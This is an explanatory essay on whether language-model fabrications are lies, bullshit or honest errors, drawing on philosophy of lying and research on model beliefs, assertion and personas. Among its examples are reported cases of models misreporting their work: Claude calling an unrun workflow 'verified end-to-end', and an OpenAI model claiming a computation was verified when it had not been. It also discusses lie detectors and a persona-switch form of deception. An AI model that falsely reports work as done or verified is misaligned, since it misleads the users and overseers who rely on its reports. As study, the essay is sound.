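# Whether language model fabrication is lying, bullshit or honest error

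## What counts as fabrication, and the three labels

Language models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their answers sometimes contain facts, sources or events that do not exist. Most researchers call this hallucination, but philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how to classify it. Some call it lying, and others call it bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of the word. It may also be an honest mistake, or none of these words may be right, since people coined them to describe one another.

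A small case illustrates the disagreement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes giving DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, this prompt: "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know ..." Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In three attempts in May 2025, the model answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", although the prompt asked for a date only if it knew the date. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn. Even a reader who had never heard of him could tell that at least two were wrong, because the three dates differ.

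Models newer than DeepSeek-V3 still do this kind of thing. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on impossible programming requests, which either called for a program that theory rules out or named something plausible that does not exist. Confident fabrication was the most common form of hallucination in every model. In the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, 29% of the hallucinated answers included some hedge, compared with 4% in the two oldest models.

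### How a model comes to answer

A model learns in two stages. In pretraining, it processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. Given any opening, it then assigns a probability to each possible next piece, which defines a probability distribution over text. At this stage, it may follow a question with more questions, because text on the internet often does. Post-training shapes it into an assistant that responds to requests and, its developers hope, does not state falsehoods with confidence. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others.

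The assistant still writes one piece of text at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next piece, picks one of the pieces at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the choice is random, the same question can get different answers.

How much the answers differ depends on how the model spreads its probability. Suppose someone asks for Albert Einstein's birthday, which appears in many texts, and the model gives 99% to "14-03". Three draws will almost always agree. Now suppose that for Kalai's birthday it gives 10% to "I don't know" and spreads the other 90% evenly over the 365 possible dates, about a quarter of one percent each. Three draws will then usually produce three different dates. These figures are only illustrative, but "I don't know" is itself one of the possible continuations, and it can be far likelier than any single date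 while still being less likely than all the dates combined.

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and many can search the web. Search reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the model may still guess when a search doesn't produce a confident answer.

### Fabrication and its neighbours

In this dispute, "fabrication" is a neutral term for a specific, plausible statement that a model produces without adequate basis and presents as fact. The answer "15-06" is specific, unlike "sometime in autumn", and plausible because it is a real date in the requested format. The model presented it as fact, with no hint of doubt.

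The definition depends on whether a statement has an adequate basis, not on whether it is true. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that, given identical instructions to name the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. If the two answers differ only because of random sampling, the right one is right by luck and has no better basis than the wrong one. Adequacy is a matter of degree, and a model that names the right variant nineteen times in twenty has a much better basis for its answer than DeepSeek-V3 had for its dates.

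Some other errors only look like fabrication. A model that repeats a common misconception has a basis for what it says, but the text it learned from was wrong. Kalai and colleagues classify such errors as "garbage in, garbage out". The model usually gives the same wrong answer however often it is asked. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish these errors from answers that change with the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made while generating text. They also separate out systematic failures of reasoning, and cases in which a model "lies" (their quotation marks) in pursuit of a reward. They think it is unhelpful to call all of these hallucination.

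Slips in reasoning are harder to separate from fabrications. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. The birthday answers varied too, so variation alone does not identify a fabrication. But the letter question contains everything needed to answer it, whereas Kalai's birthday could not have been worked out from the question. DeepSeek-V3 handles text in chunks (here D, EEP, SEE and K), which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells the word out before answering, reliably gets the count right.

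Requested fiction is clearly not fabrication. If someone asks for a story about a professor, the model may invent the professor and a birthday, but it doesn't present either as fact.

Some researchers prefer the word confabulation to hallucination, but they disagree on what it means. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) use it for wrong answers that change with the seed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for cases in which the model stays wrong whatever the seed or other settings, for instance because its training data lacked the fact. The wrong answer about sotorasib is therefore a confabulation only under the 2024 definition, because another sample gives the right answer. DeepSeek-V3's three dates may fit both definitions, because they differed between attempts and were all wrong.

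### Three labels and four questions

Lying is traditionally defined as stating something one believes is false so that the hearer will believe it, though philosophers have proposed rival definitions. Bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, is speech by someone indifferent to whether it is true. An honest error is a false statement that the speaker believes and expresses with no more confidence than they have.

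The same false statement can be a lie, bullshit or an honest error. Suppose a reporter phones three of Kalai's acquaintances to ask for his birthday, and each of them says 3 July. Anna knows it is in autumn and wants to mislead the reporter, so she is lying. Ben has no idea and says the first date that comes to mind to end the call, which is bullshit. Carla has confused Kalai with somebody else and is quite sure of the date, so she is making an honest error. Which label applies depends on the answers to four questions about the speaker.

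One question is whether the speaker asserted anything. A speaker who asserts something presents it as true and is answerable for it. An actor who says "I was born on 3 July" on stage has asserted nothing about his own birthday, so nobody can accuse him of lying about it. When a model produces a statement, it is unclear who, if anyone, is answerable for it.

The labels depend partly on what the speaker believed and how strongly. Philosophers measure strength of belief as a credence between 0 and 1. Somebody who picks one date out of 365 with nothing to go on should have a credence of about 0.003 in it, and so think it about 99.7% likely to be false. Kalai and colleagues remark that a model would sound unnatural if it reported such a number with every answer. Such a guess is hard to classify as a belief or a disbelief, because the guesser thinks the date is almost certainly wrong but has no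 better one in mind. There may also be no belief to measure. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a paper on measuring models' uncertainty, treats incompatible answers to one question as a sign that the model has no stable underlying belief.

We can test whether a belief governed what a speaker said by asking what they would have said had the belief been different. If Carla had thought Kalai was born in May, she would have said May. Anna's belief governs her words too, since she has to know roughly when the birthday is to steer the reporter away from it. Ben, however, would have given the same answer whatever the truth was.

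Anna aims to mislead the reporter about the date. Ben does not care what the reporter believes about it, although he may want the reporter to think he knows the date.

| | Asserted? | Belief about the statement | Did belief govern the words? | Aim to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Yes | Believes it false | Yes | Yes, about the fact |
| Bullshit | At least in appearance | Any, or none | No | Not about the fact; perhaps about what the speaker is doing |
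| Honest error | Yes | Believes it, as strongly as the words suggest | Yes | No |

Some speakers don't fit exactly into one row of the table. Someone who is 60% sure the date is 3 July and states it without qualification says what she believes, but expresses more confidence than she has. A model might have no beliefs or aims, in which case none of the rows would apply to it.

### Four test cases

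The birthday example is the simplest case for these questions. The model had a small, fixed set of possible answers, was explicitly invited not to answer, and probably didn't know the birthday.

An invented list of articles is more elaborate than an invented date, because the model composes something new instead of just picking a date, and the details support one another. A user asks for five articles on a narrow subject and receives five, with authors, titles, journals and years, but none of the articles exists. Kalai and colleagues recorded a similar case when they asked three models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT produced "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", DeepSeek's model produced "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and placed it at Harvard, and Meta's Llama produced a third title and placed it at MIT. The real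 dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. ChatGPT had the university right and missed the year by one, so an answer of this kind can mix well-founded details with baseless ones.

The misconception is included for contrast. If a model has learned from inaccurate websites that people use only a tenth of their brains, and says so every time, the claim is not a fabrication by the definition above. It looks like the best candidate for honest error. A classification needs to distinguish this case from the birthday to be of much use.

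The last case is a model claiming to have run code that it never ran. In a real example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, an employee asked Claude to rebuild a workflow that produces revenue reports. Claude was supposed to execute the workflow, but it ran several checks that did not involve doing so and told the employee that the result was "verified end-to-end". The employee ran it immediately and it failed. Among 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model, Anthropic classified 16 as cases where Claude reported work as done or verified when it was not, and 41 as cases where Claude stated unverified guesses as fact.

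DeepSeek-V3 may never have seen Kalai's birthday in its training text, but the record of what Claude had and had not run was in the session itself. That makes ignorance a weaker excuse for Claude, though it does not show that Claude consulted the record before it wrote the sentence. In another session, Claude reported a security problem based on a test that it had set up but never run. When the user objected, Claude wrote that one of its own words had been "doing dishonest work". This remark is weak evidence about how Claude came to make the original claim, because Claude produced it after a challenge and by the same process that produced the claim.

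OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar case in stronger terms. A model updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, "even though it knew it had not". The word "knew" comes from an automated monitor that OpenAI uses to look for misbehaviour in its models' work. Much of the dispute is about whether that word is justified.

### What hangs on the label

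The choice of label matters most obviously because it affects who gets blamed, for example when a lawyer files a brief full of cases that a model invented. Saying that the model lied treats it as the culprit, which may lead people to blame its makers less. Calling the invention an honest error makes it sound like bad luck. People who call it bullshit tend to look beyond the single answer to the people who built a system that talks this way and those who chose to rely on it.

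The labels also point to different remedies. If the trouble is missing or faulty knowledge, better data and web search should help. If models guess because training rewards guesses, as Kalai and colleagues argue, developers need to change what they reward. Neither remedy would do much about a model that had the correct answer and gave a different one. Detection methods also suit some kinds of fabrication better than others. Farquhar and colleagues sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree in meaning. This should flag the birthday easily. It doesn't help with the brain myth, which comes out the same each time, and they say the method does not cover outputs that are systematically bad.

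What a fabrication shows about a model's honesty matters most to people responsible for oversight, which means checking and correcting what models do. Honesty is saying what one believes, and accuracy is believing and saying what is true. A wrong birthday is a failure of accuracy. If it is also a failure of honesty, it might be a sign that the model will be dishonest when it reports on its own work, where a false statement can do far more damage.

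The developers do not classify these cases consistently. Anthropic discusses wrong dates and made-up citations in a chapter on honesty, but describes them as a problem of "knowledge-calibration", meaning a poor match between a model's confidence and what it knows. OpenAI measures factual errors in a chapter on hallucination. In a separate chapter on alignment (whether models behave as their makers and users intend), it counts fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and misrepresented work as three kinds of misaligned behaviour. DeepSeek-V3's "15-06" could go in either OpenAI chapter, and arguably fits two of the three kinds of misaligned behaviour.

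## Whether a language model can believe, assert or intend

Calling an answer a lie, an honest error or bullshit assumes something about whoever gave it. Lies and honest errors both require beliefs, and a lie also requires assertion and, on most accounts, an intention to be believed. Bullshit requires less, though hard bullshit still requires that the speaker intend to mislead the audience about what he is up to. Soft bullshit involves no such intention, only a lack of concern for whether the words are true. When Ben named a date to get the reporter off the phone, he was producing hard bullshit if he wanted the reporter to think he knew the birthday, and soft bullshit if he cared about neither the truth nor what the reporter thought of him.

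DeepSeek-V3's answer "15-06" is therefore a lie only if the model has beliefs and can assert things, and hard bullshit only if it has intentions. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about all three conditions.

### Belief

The biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu wrote in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023) that a language model does not have "beliefs in the conventional sense". When ChatGPT outputs the claim that 2.5 billion people live on Mars, they argue, it is working as designed. It makes up plausible replies from its training text and fills gaps in that text with guesses. In *Conversations with Chatbots*, Connolly likewise sees no good reason in the design of chatbots to credit them with intention, belief or knowledge.

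A common argument that language models cannot have beliefs is that they only predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses the goal of a system's training with the way the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth in some domains because it helped them do that. A model might likewise keep track of which statements are true because that helps it predict text. This reply shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether they do.

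A researcher can find out how strongly a person believes something by paying for accurate forecasts. Under one scheme, the Brier score, someone who announces a credence of x in a statement receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If their real credence is p, they can expect p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²) dollars. This is highest when x = p, so they have a financial reason to report their real credence. Suppose someone has no idea when Kalai was born and gives 15 June a credence of 1/365. Announcing certainty would earn them about a quarter of a cent on average, and announcing 1/365 would earn them about 99.7 cents. A language model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

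Researchers can, however, read every number inside a model as it runs, change some of them and see how the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation that marks sentences as true or false, or with a level of confidence, and that helps determine what the model writes. They set four requirements for calling such a representation belief-like. It should be accurate, coherent (it should not mark both a statement and its negation as true), uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. A representation can meet each requirement to different degrees, so on this account a state can be more or less of a belief.

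Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think that models already meet some of the requirements for belief. They cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark on two of Meta's Llama models, in which shifting the internal activity along a particular direction made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is evidence that the models use an internal representation of truth, as well as that the representation is accurate. But a model could have such a mechanism for familiar facts and still have no belief about Kalai's birthday.

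The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called this the intentional stance, and it does not require finding beliefs inside the system. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, apply it to language models. On their account, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief lets us predict what the system does. Programmers often take this stance. For example, a programmer might say that Gemini, Google's model, is confused because it thinks the project uses a different software tool, and then correct the prompt.

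By this test, a model that always repeats the myth that we use only a tenth of our brains believes it, because attributing that belief to the model predicts its answer each time. Attributing to DeepSeek-V3 the belief that Kalai was born on 15 June would not have predicted its next answer, which was 1 January. It might be more useful to say that the model believed it did not know the date and wanted to give one anyway. But a model that had no beliefs about its own ignorance, and habitually answered questions about dates with dates, would have behaved the same way.

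Smith and colleagues explain why such ties are hard to break. If we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. With an animal, we can usually assume that it wants food, safety or a mate, and infer what it believes from what it does. We know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. A chatbot also acts only by talking, so when it contradicts itself, no other action shows which statement it believed. Claude's false report that it had verified a workflow could offer more evidence, because Claude could also run programs. If it had gone back to run the workflow, that would have suggested it believed the work was unfinished.

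### Assertion

Even a model with beliefs could not lie unless it could assert something. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that a speaker can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and those who deal with the speaker can sanction it. A model that has only been pretrained does not meet the first condition. Post-training for correctness may give its outputs that function, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that nobody can sanction the model.

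Butlin and Viebahn define a sanction as a loss of credibility that matters to the speaker. As Williams and Bayne set out the argument, sanctions require listeners to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and the loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, and people's ratings shape its behaviour during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the part of post-training that rewards responses people rate highly. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot, since that would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something. They compare a chatbot to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after people have pressed a button enough times to report wrong readings. The thermometer responds to complaints, but it seems implausible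 that it asserts the temperature or that the button punishes it.

Williams and Bayne take these objections seriously but hesitate to conclude that chatbots assert nothing. Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot can defend a statement, explain it and withdraw it when challenged. It can also ask questions, issue warnings and tell stories. Researchers who worry about fabrication already assume that models present only some of their outputs as fact. Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She has some of the abilities that assertion requires, but only partly, so they call her answer proto-assertion. They think chatbots do something similar, with a different mix of abilities. If so, a model could presumably do something similar to lying but not quite lying. Some philosophers would reject this middle ground. Williams and Bayne quote Green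 and Michel, who doubt that anything can be a speech act "in part, or to some degree".

Someone other than the model may be making the assertion. When a father sends his young daughter to the shop to ask for flour, she speaks but the request is his. Similarly, when a police department lets an AI system issue traffic fines, the system's statements may be the department's. It is harder to attribute "15-06" to someone else, because nobody at DeepSeek chose or endorsed that answer. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (Löhr 2025) argues that responsibility for what chatbots say therefore seems to fall on the chatbots themselves. Löhr thinks that either chatbots do not really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility. The philosopher Neri Marsili thinks that there are several legitimate notions of assertion, and that models assert in some senses but not others.

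Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that the output of chatbots is "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". Standard theories of language trace meaning to a speaker's intentions, to the conventions a speaker follows or to the right causal links with the world, and Mallory argues that chatbots do not meet these conditions. But people can still use the output in a game of make-believe. In a play, a banana can be the dagger that stabs Caesar, whatever the farmer who grew it had in mind. Text on a screen can likewise be a prop in a game where a character, the chatbot, answers questions.

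Mallory uses this idea to reinterpret a story about ELIZA, a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum thought such programs could cause delusional thinking in normal people. Mallory thinks the secretary was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

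People can also learn about the real world through make-believe. They "ask" a pocket calculator for a sum and rely on the "answer", although the calculator doesn't understand numerals. It seems to follow that DeepSeek-V3's wrong date could be a lie or a mistake only within the make-believe, where a character said it. Outside the make-believe, it would be more like a bad reading from an instrument. Williams and Bayne object that this treats chatbots like calculators, when they are really closer to human speakers. Mallory accepts the comparison but restricts the theory to the chatbots of the time, and allows that later systems might have intentions and follow conventions.

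### Intention

Hard bullshit, and lying on most accounts, require a speaker who is trying to affect the hearer's mind. A statement can mislead people without any such attempt. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned only that whining leads to the garden. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. We can test whether the dog is more like the insect or the poker player by varying what its owner seems to believe. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, this suggests a learned habit.

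DeepSeek-V3's dates look more like such a habit than like a bluff. Training may simply have taught the model to answer a request for a date with a date. There is no sign in the three answers that the model was adjusting them to what the user would believe, but answers that short would be unlikely to show it.

There is some evidence that models have internal states resembling simple intentions. Williams and Bayne cite experiments by Todd and colleagues, who found patterns of activity that represent a task, such as naming a country's capital. By intervening on a pattern, the researchers could start or interrupt the task. Such a pattern directs what the model does, as an intention would. But hard bullshit needs a far more complex intention, such as an intention to make the user think that the model knows the capital.

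In their Undark essay, Bergstrom and Ogbunu suggest that the intention behind a model's bullshit may belong to its designers, who built it to impress or persuade people without regard for the truth. The company would then be bullshitting through the model, even if nobody there intended any particular false answer.

### Working definitions of belief

To decide which statements count as lies, researchers who study lying in models define belief by what they can observe. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) use the term "default belief" for an answer that the ordinary helpful assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They ask the assistant each question five times, and also ask the same model under a prompt such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist." If the assistant says that the 1969 Moon landing was real and the conspiracy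 theorist says that the government filmed it on a Hollywood set, the conspiracy theorist's answer counts as a lie, even though it fits the role.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) define a model's belief as what it consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie, and note that this separates lying from hallucination. A typical fabrication contradicts nothing that the model consistently asserts. DeepSeek-V3 gave no consistent date for Kalai's birthday, so by this definition it had no belief about the date, and its answers were neither lies nor honest errors.

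The definitions provide little information about the model's confidence. Five matching answers do not show whether it was as confident as it sounded, which matters for honest error. Von Klinski and colleagues also discard questions that the assistant gets wrong. This suits a study of whether detectors can recover a model's knowledge, but it excludes the brain myth and every other candidate for honest error.

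Consistent answers can also come from habit. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. An experimenter who recorded only the first word of each answer might conclude that the model believes 3 + 5 is not 8.

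Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, leave intent aside and define a "knowing falsehood" as a statement in a model's reply that the model believes to be false, given everything that comes before the reply, including the model's own reasoning. Such a statement may even be true, if the model is wrong about it. They accept any one of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

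- The text before the reply contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool's output that states it.
- The text contains some pressure to say the opposite, and the model very probably states the belief once the experimenters make the smallest change that removes the pressure.
- The model performs well on a body of training text, and could not have done so without absorbing the fact.

Claude's "verified end-to-end" plausibly counts as a knowing falsehood on the first ground, because of the session record. But an employee who overlooks a line in a log also has the evidence in front of him, and most people would call his report careless, not a lie.

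DeepSeek-V3's dates probably don't count on any of the three grounds. If a gentler prompt led the model to say "I don't know" every time, that would suggest it believed that it did not know the date, not that it believed 15 June was wrong. The original prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it, so by giving one the model implied that it knew. But the definition covers only what a reply asserts, so it probably wouldn't cover this implied claim.

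### The persona problem

To apply these definitions, we need to know whose beliefs to ask about. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting a story or an argument requires a grasp of what the people in it want and believe. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users mostly deal with. On this view, it makes sense to attribute beliefs to the Assistant, as we do to people in a novel, but attributing them to the underlying network is more doubtful.

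They illustrate the difficulty with a network that can simulate two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows only about events up to 2020. Developers then train the network to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate a dishonest Alice, who knows the results and pretends not to. Or it might simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In that case "no persona is ever lying", because Bob doesn't know the results and Alice isn't the one answering, but the user is no better informed than if Alice had lied.

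Comparing the answer with the assistant's default belief would not expose the switch. The assistant would deny knowing the results every time, even with no incentive in the prompt, so its default belief would be that it doesn't know them. The training-based ground that *Telling FIBS* gives for attributing belief might expose the switch, because it applies to the model as a whole. But then the supposed liar would be the network, and Marks and colleagues hesitate to credit the network with beliefs.

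Prompts can also change what a model seems to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt changed its belief about its identity. They also gave Gemini prompts from MASK, an honesty test that puts models in invented scenarios, such as guarding secret documents under the White House. In these scenarios, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again, which suggests it had only been playing a part. Von Klinski and colleagues judge what a model says in any role against the default assistant's beliefs. They do this for safety, because the user reads the same false content whatever produced it. That is a good reason to flag the content, but it doesn't show that the model believed the content was false while playing the role.

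The persona view may also explain some claims to have run code. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro and had made mistakes copying a number by hand. Marks and colleagues think that the network draws on the people in its training text when it portrays the Assistant, and many of those people would have had laptops. A character based on them may be telling the truth, within the story, when it says it ran code on a laptop.

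Wrong dates may have a different cause. Marks and colleagues point out that if a character in a novel says water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known better. DeepSeek-V3 may have been like the ignorant author, portraying a well-informed assistant without having the information.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains. In one experiment, they wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it strongly prefers not to do. They then had the model continue the message, so that it was writing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. The coin favoured the preferred task 88% of the time and the other task 1%. Over many versions of the test, the same network before post-training typically gave each side about 50%. The Assistant's preferences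 may influence text that isn't the Assistant's, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. If it has, something other than a persona might be able to intend to deceive.

### If models have no beliefs

If Bergstrom and Ogbunu are right that models have no beliefs, a model can neither lie nor make an honest error, because both require it to have a belief about whether what it says is true. Even a model that states the brain myth would only be repeating a false sentence. So anyone who denies that models lie because they have no minds cannot excuse their fabrications as innocent mistakes. If models also have no intentions, they cannot produce hard bullshit, unless the relevant intention is the designers'.

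The term "soft bullshit" still applies to a model that cannot care about the truth, since such a model has no concern for it. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that ChatGPT and similar systems are technically bullshit machines because they "cannot care" whether what they say is true. But a stopped clock cannot care either, and few people would call it a bullshitter. Those who apply the word to models need some further difference between the two, perhaps that only the model's output passes for assertion.

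Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "bullshit", "hallucination" and "confabulation" as metaphors, taken from human minds, that do not help us understand why chatbots get facts wrong. Without these words, we could say that DeepSeek-V3 probably spread its probability over many dates and random sampling picked one, or that Claude's report did not match the record of its session. We can give both descriptions without attributing any belief to the model, so they give us no grounds to call it honest or dishonest.

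## Fabrication as lying

Suppose that models can have beliefs and make assertions after all, and that DeepSeek-V3 asserted that the birthday was "15-06" while giving that date a credence of 1/365. Whether it lied then depends on whether a liar must intend to deceive, and on how sure a liar must be that the statement is false. Philosophers disagree about both.

### The traditional definition

James Mahon sets out the traditional definition of lying in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). You lie if you make a statement to somebody else, you believe it is false, and you intend them to believe it is true.

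A lie doesn't have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins but tells the guards he is hiding in the cemetery, and Gris turns out to be there. On the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied even though what he said was true. Likewise, if a model lies when it names a random date, it lies even if the date happens to be right.

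A lie doesn't have to fool anyone. DeepSeek-V3's false answers about Kalai's birthday couldn't have fooled Kalai, one of the researchers who reported them. But the prompt didn't indicate who the user was, so the model could still have been trying to deceive the user.

However, the model's dates look more like a learned habit than an attempt to deceive. Without an intention to deceive, "15-06" is not a lie on the traditional definition, even if the model gave that date a low probability of being correct.

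Some philosophers hold that lying requires an intention to deceive, but not necessarily about whether the statement is true. For Bernard Williams, it is enough to intend the hearer to think that you believe the statement. For Jennifer Lackey, it is enough to intend to conceal information. Ben, who named a random date to get the reporter off the phone, must have thought the date was almost certainly wrong, and he didn't care whether the reporter believed it. He still lied by Williams's definition if he wanted the reporter to think that he believed it himself, and by Lackey's if he wanted to hide that he had no idea. Lackey's definition would apply in the same way to a model that wanted to hide its ignorance.

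### Lying without trying to deceive

Other philosophers don't think lying requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson describes a student who cheated in an exam and tells the dean that he didn't. The student thinks the dean knows he is guilty, but he also knows the dean punishes only students who confess. He isn't trying to change the dean's mind, yet Carson thinks he is lying. Roy Sorensen calls such statements bald-faced lies. In one of his examples, an unwanted caller phones a maestro and hears him playing the piano, but the maestro's servant claims to be just dusting the keys.

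Sorensen defines lying as "just asserting what one does not believe". Actors and people joking also say things they don't believe, so the definition needs a way to distinguish their words from assertions. Sorensen's test is whether someone with only the statement to go on might believe it. The date "15-06" passes this test, but "30-02" would fail because February never has 30 days.

Jennifer Saul proposes that people lie when they say something they believe is false and take themselves to be in a "warranting context", where saying something amounts to guaranteeing that it is true. She makes exceptions for slips of the tongue, metaphor, hyperbole and irony. Under Andreas Stokke's definition, people lie when they say something they believe is false and thereby propose adding it to the common ground, which is what everyone in a conversation accepts for the purposes of that conversation.

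If lying requires a guarantee, a speaker's reputation can affect whether they are lying. Carson gives the example of two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate the highest price they would pay, each knowing that the other does the same. He thinks they guarantee nothing and so aren't lying. Chatbots usually come with a warning that they make mistakes. If every user believed the warning and the model could detect this, the dates it gives might carry no guarantee either, and a model could stop being a liar by becoming notorious for fabrication. Carson criticises a rival definition for implying that a notoriously dishonest person cannot lie to people who distrust him, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that his own definition implies this too.

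### How sure a liar must be

Saul's and Stokke's definitions of lying, like the traditional one, require the speaker to believe that the statement is false. A speaker who gives the statement a 1/365 chance of being true does not clearly believe that it is false. Someone with one of 365 raffle tickets might say she believes her ticket will lose, or only that it very probably will.

Carson (2010) avoids the problem by allowing a lie to be a statement that the speaker believes to be "false or probably false". In his alternative wording, the speaker need only lack the belief that the statement is true. Both versions also require the speaker to guarantee the statement and the statement to be false, although he is willing to drop the requirement of falsity. Seana Shiffrin similarly holds that people are lying if they assert something without qualification when they have no view about whether it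 is true. According to Pepp's *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think*, Saul disagrees and thinks that someone who says something they are unsure of is bullshitting.

According to Marsili (2014), in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, a liar asserts something that they think is more likely to be false than true, so their credence in it must be below 0.5. Marsili supports this in *Lying*, a later paper on whether liars need knowledge, with the example of a cook whose guest has a mild intolerance to nutmeg and asks whether there is any in the curry. The cook made the curry the day before with lots of spices, and is fairly confident but not certain that nutmeg was one of them. He can't be bothered to make something else, so he says that he didn't put any in. Marsili says philosophers broadly agree that this is intuitively a lie.

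Marsili's account, which is based on degrees of belief, doesn't count all overstated confidence as lying. Someone who is only 60% sure of a date but states it as fact isn't lying on this account, because they still think the date is more likely to be right than wrong.

Sam Fox Krauss (2017) also works with degrees of belief but looks at the effect on the hearer. Roughly, he requires a liar to expect that a hearer who trusts them will end up with a less accurate belief. The Brier score can measure accuracy, scaled here so that 1 is best and 0 is worst. Suppose the user has no idea when Kalai's birthday is, trusts the model and becomes certain that it is 15 June. If the chance that this is right is 1/365, the user's expected score falls from almost 1 to almost 0, which meets Krauss's condition.

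Ben Holguín (2019) argues for a much stricter condition, that people lie only when they know that what they say is false. On this view, the birthday answer probably wasn't a lie, even though the model was almost sure that the date was wrong. Many philosophers think that you can't know your lottery ticket will lose just because the odds are long, even if you are justified in being highly confident that it will. Peet (2024), in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, uses this gap between justified confidence and knowledge to explain how people can drop obvious hints and still deny them. DeepSeek-V3's only reason to think that 15 June was wrong would also have been the odds, since there were 364 other dates. Anna, by contrast, knew that 3 July was wrong because she knew that Kalai was born in autumn.

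### The birthday answer under each definition

The table gives the verdict on "15-06" for two credences. The date was wrong, and the table assumes that the model asserted it, guaranteed its truth and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

| Definition | What the speaker must think or want | Credence 1/365 | Credence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Believes it false and intends the hearer to believe it | Not a lie | Not a lie |
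| Sorensen | Does not believe it | Lie | Lie only if 0.6 is too low for belief |
| Saul; Stokke | Believes it false | Lie if near-certainty is enough for belief | Not a lie |
| Carson, main wording | Believes it false or probably false | Lie | Not a lie |
| Carson, alternative wording | Does not believe it true | Lie | Lie only if 0.6 is too low for belief |
| Marsili | More confident that it is false than that it is true | Lie | Not a lie |
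| Krauss | Expects a trusting hearer to become less accurate | Lie, if the hearer had no idea | Depends on what the hearer thought before |
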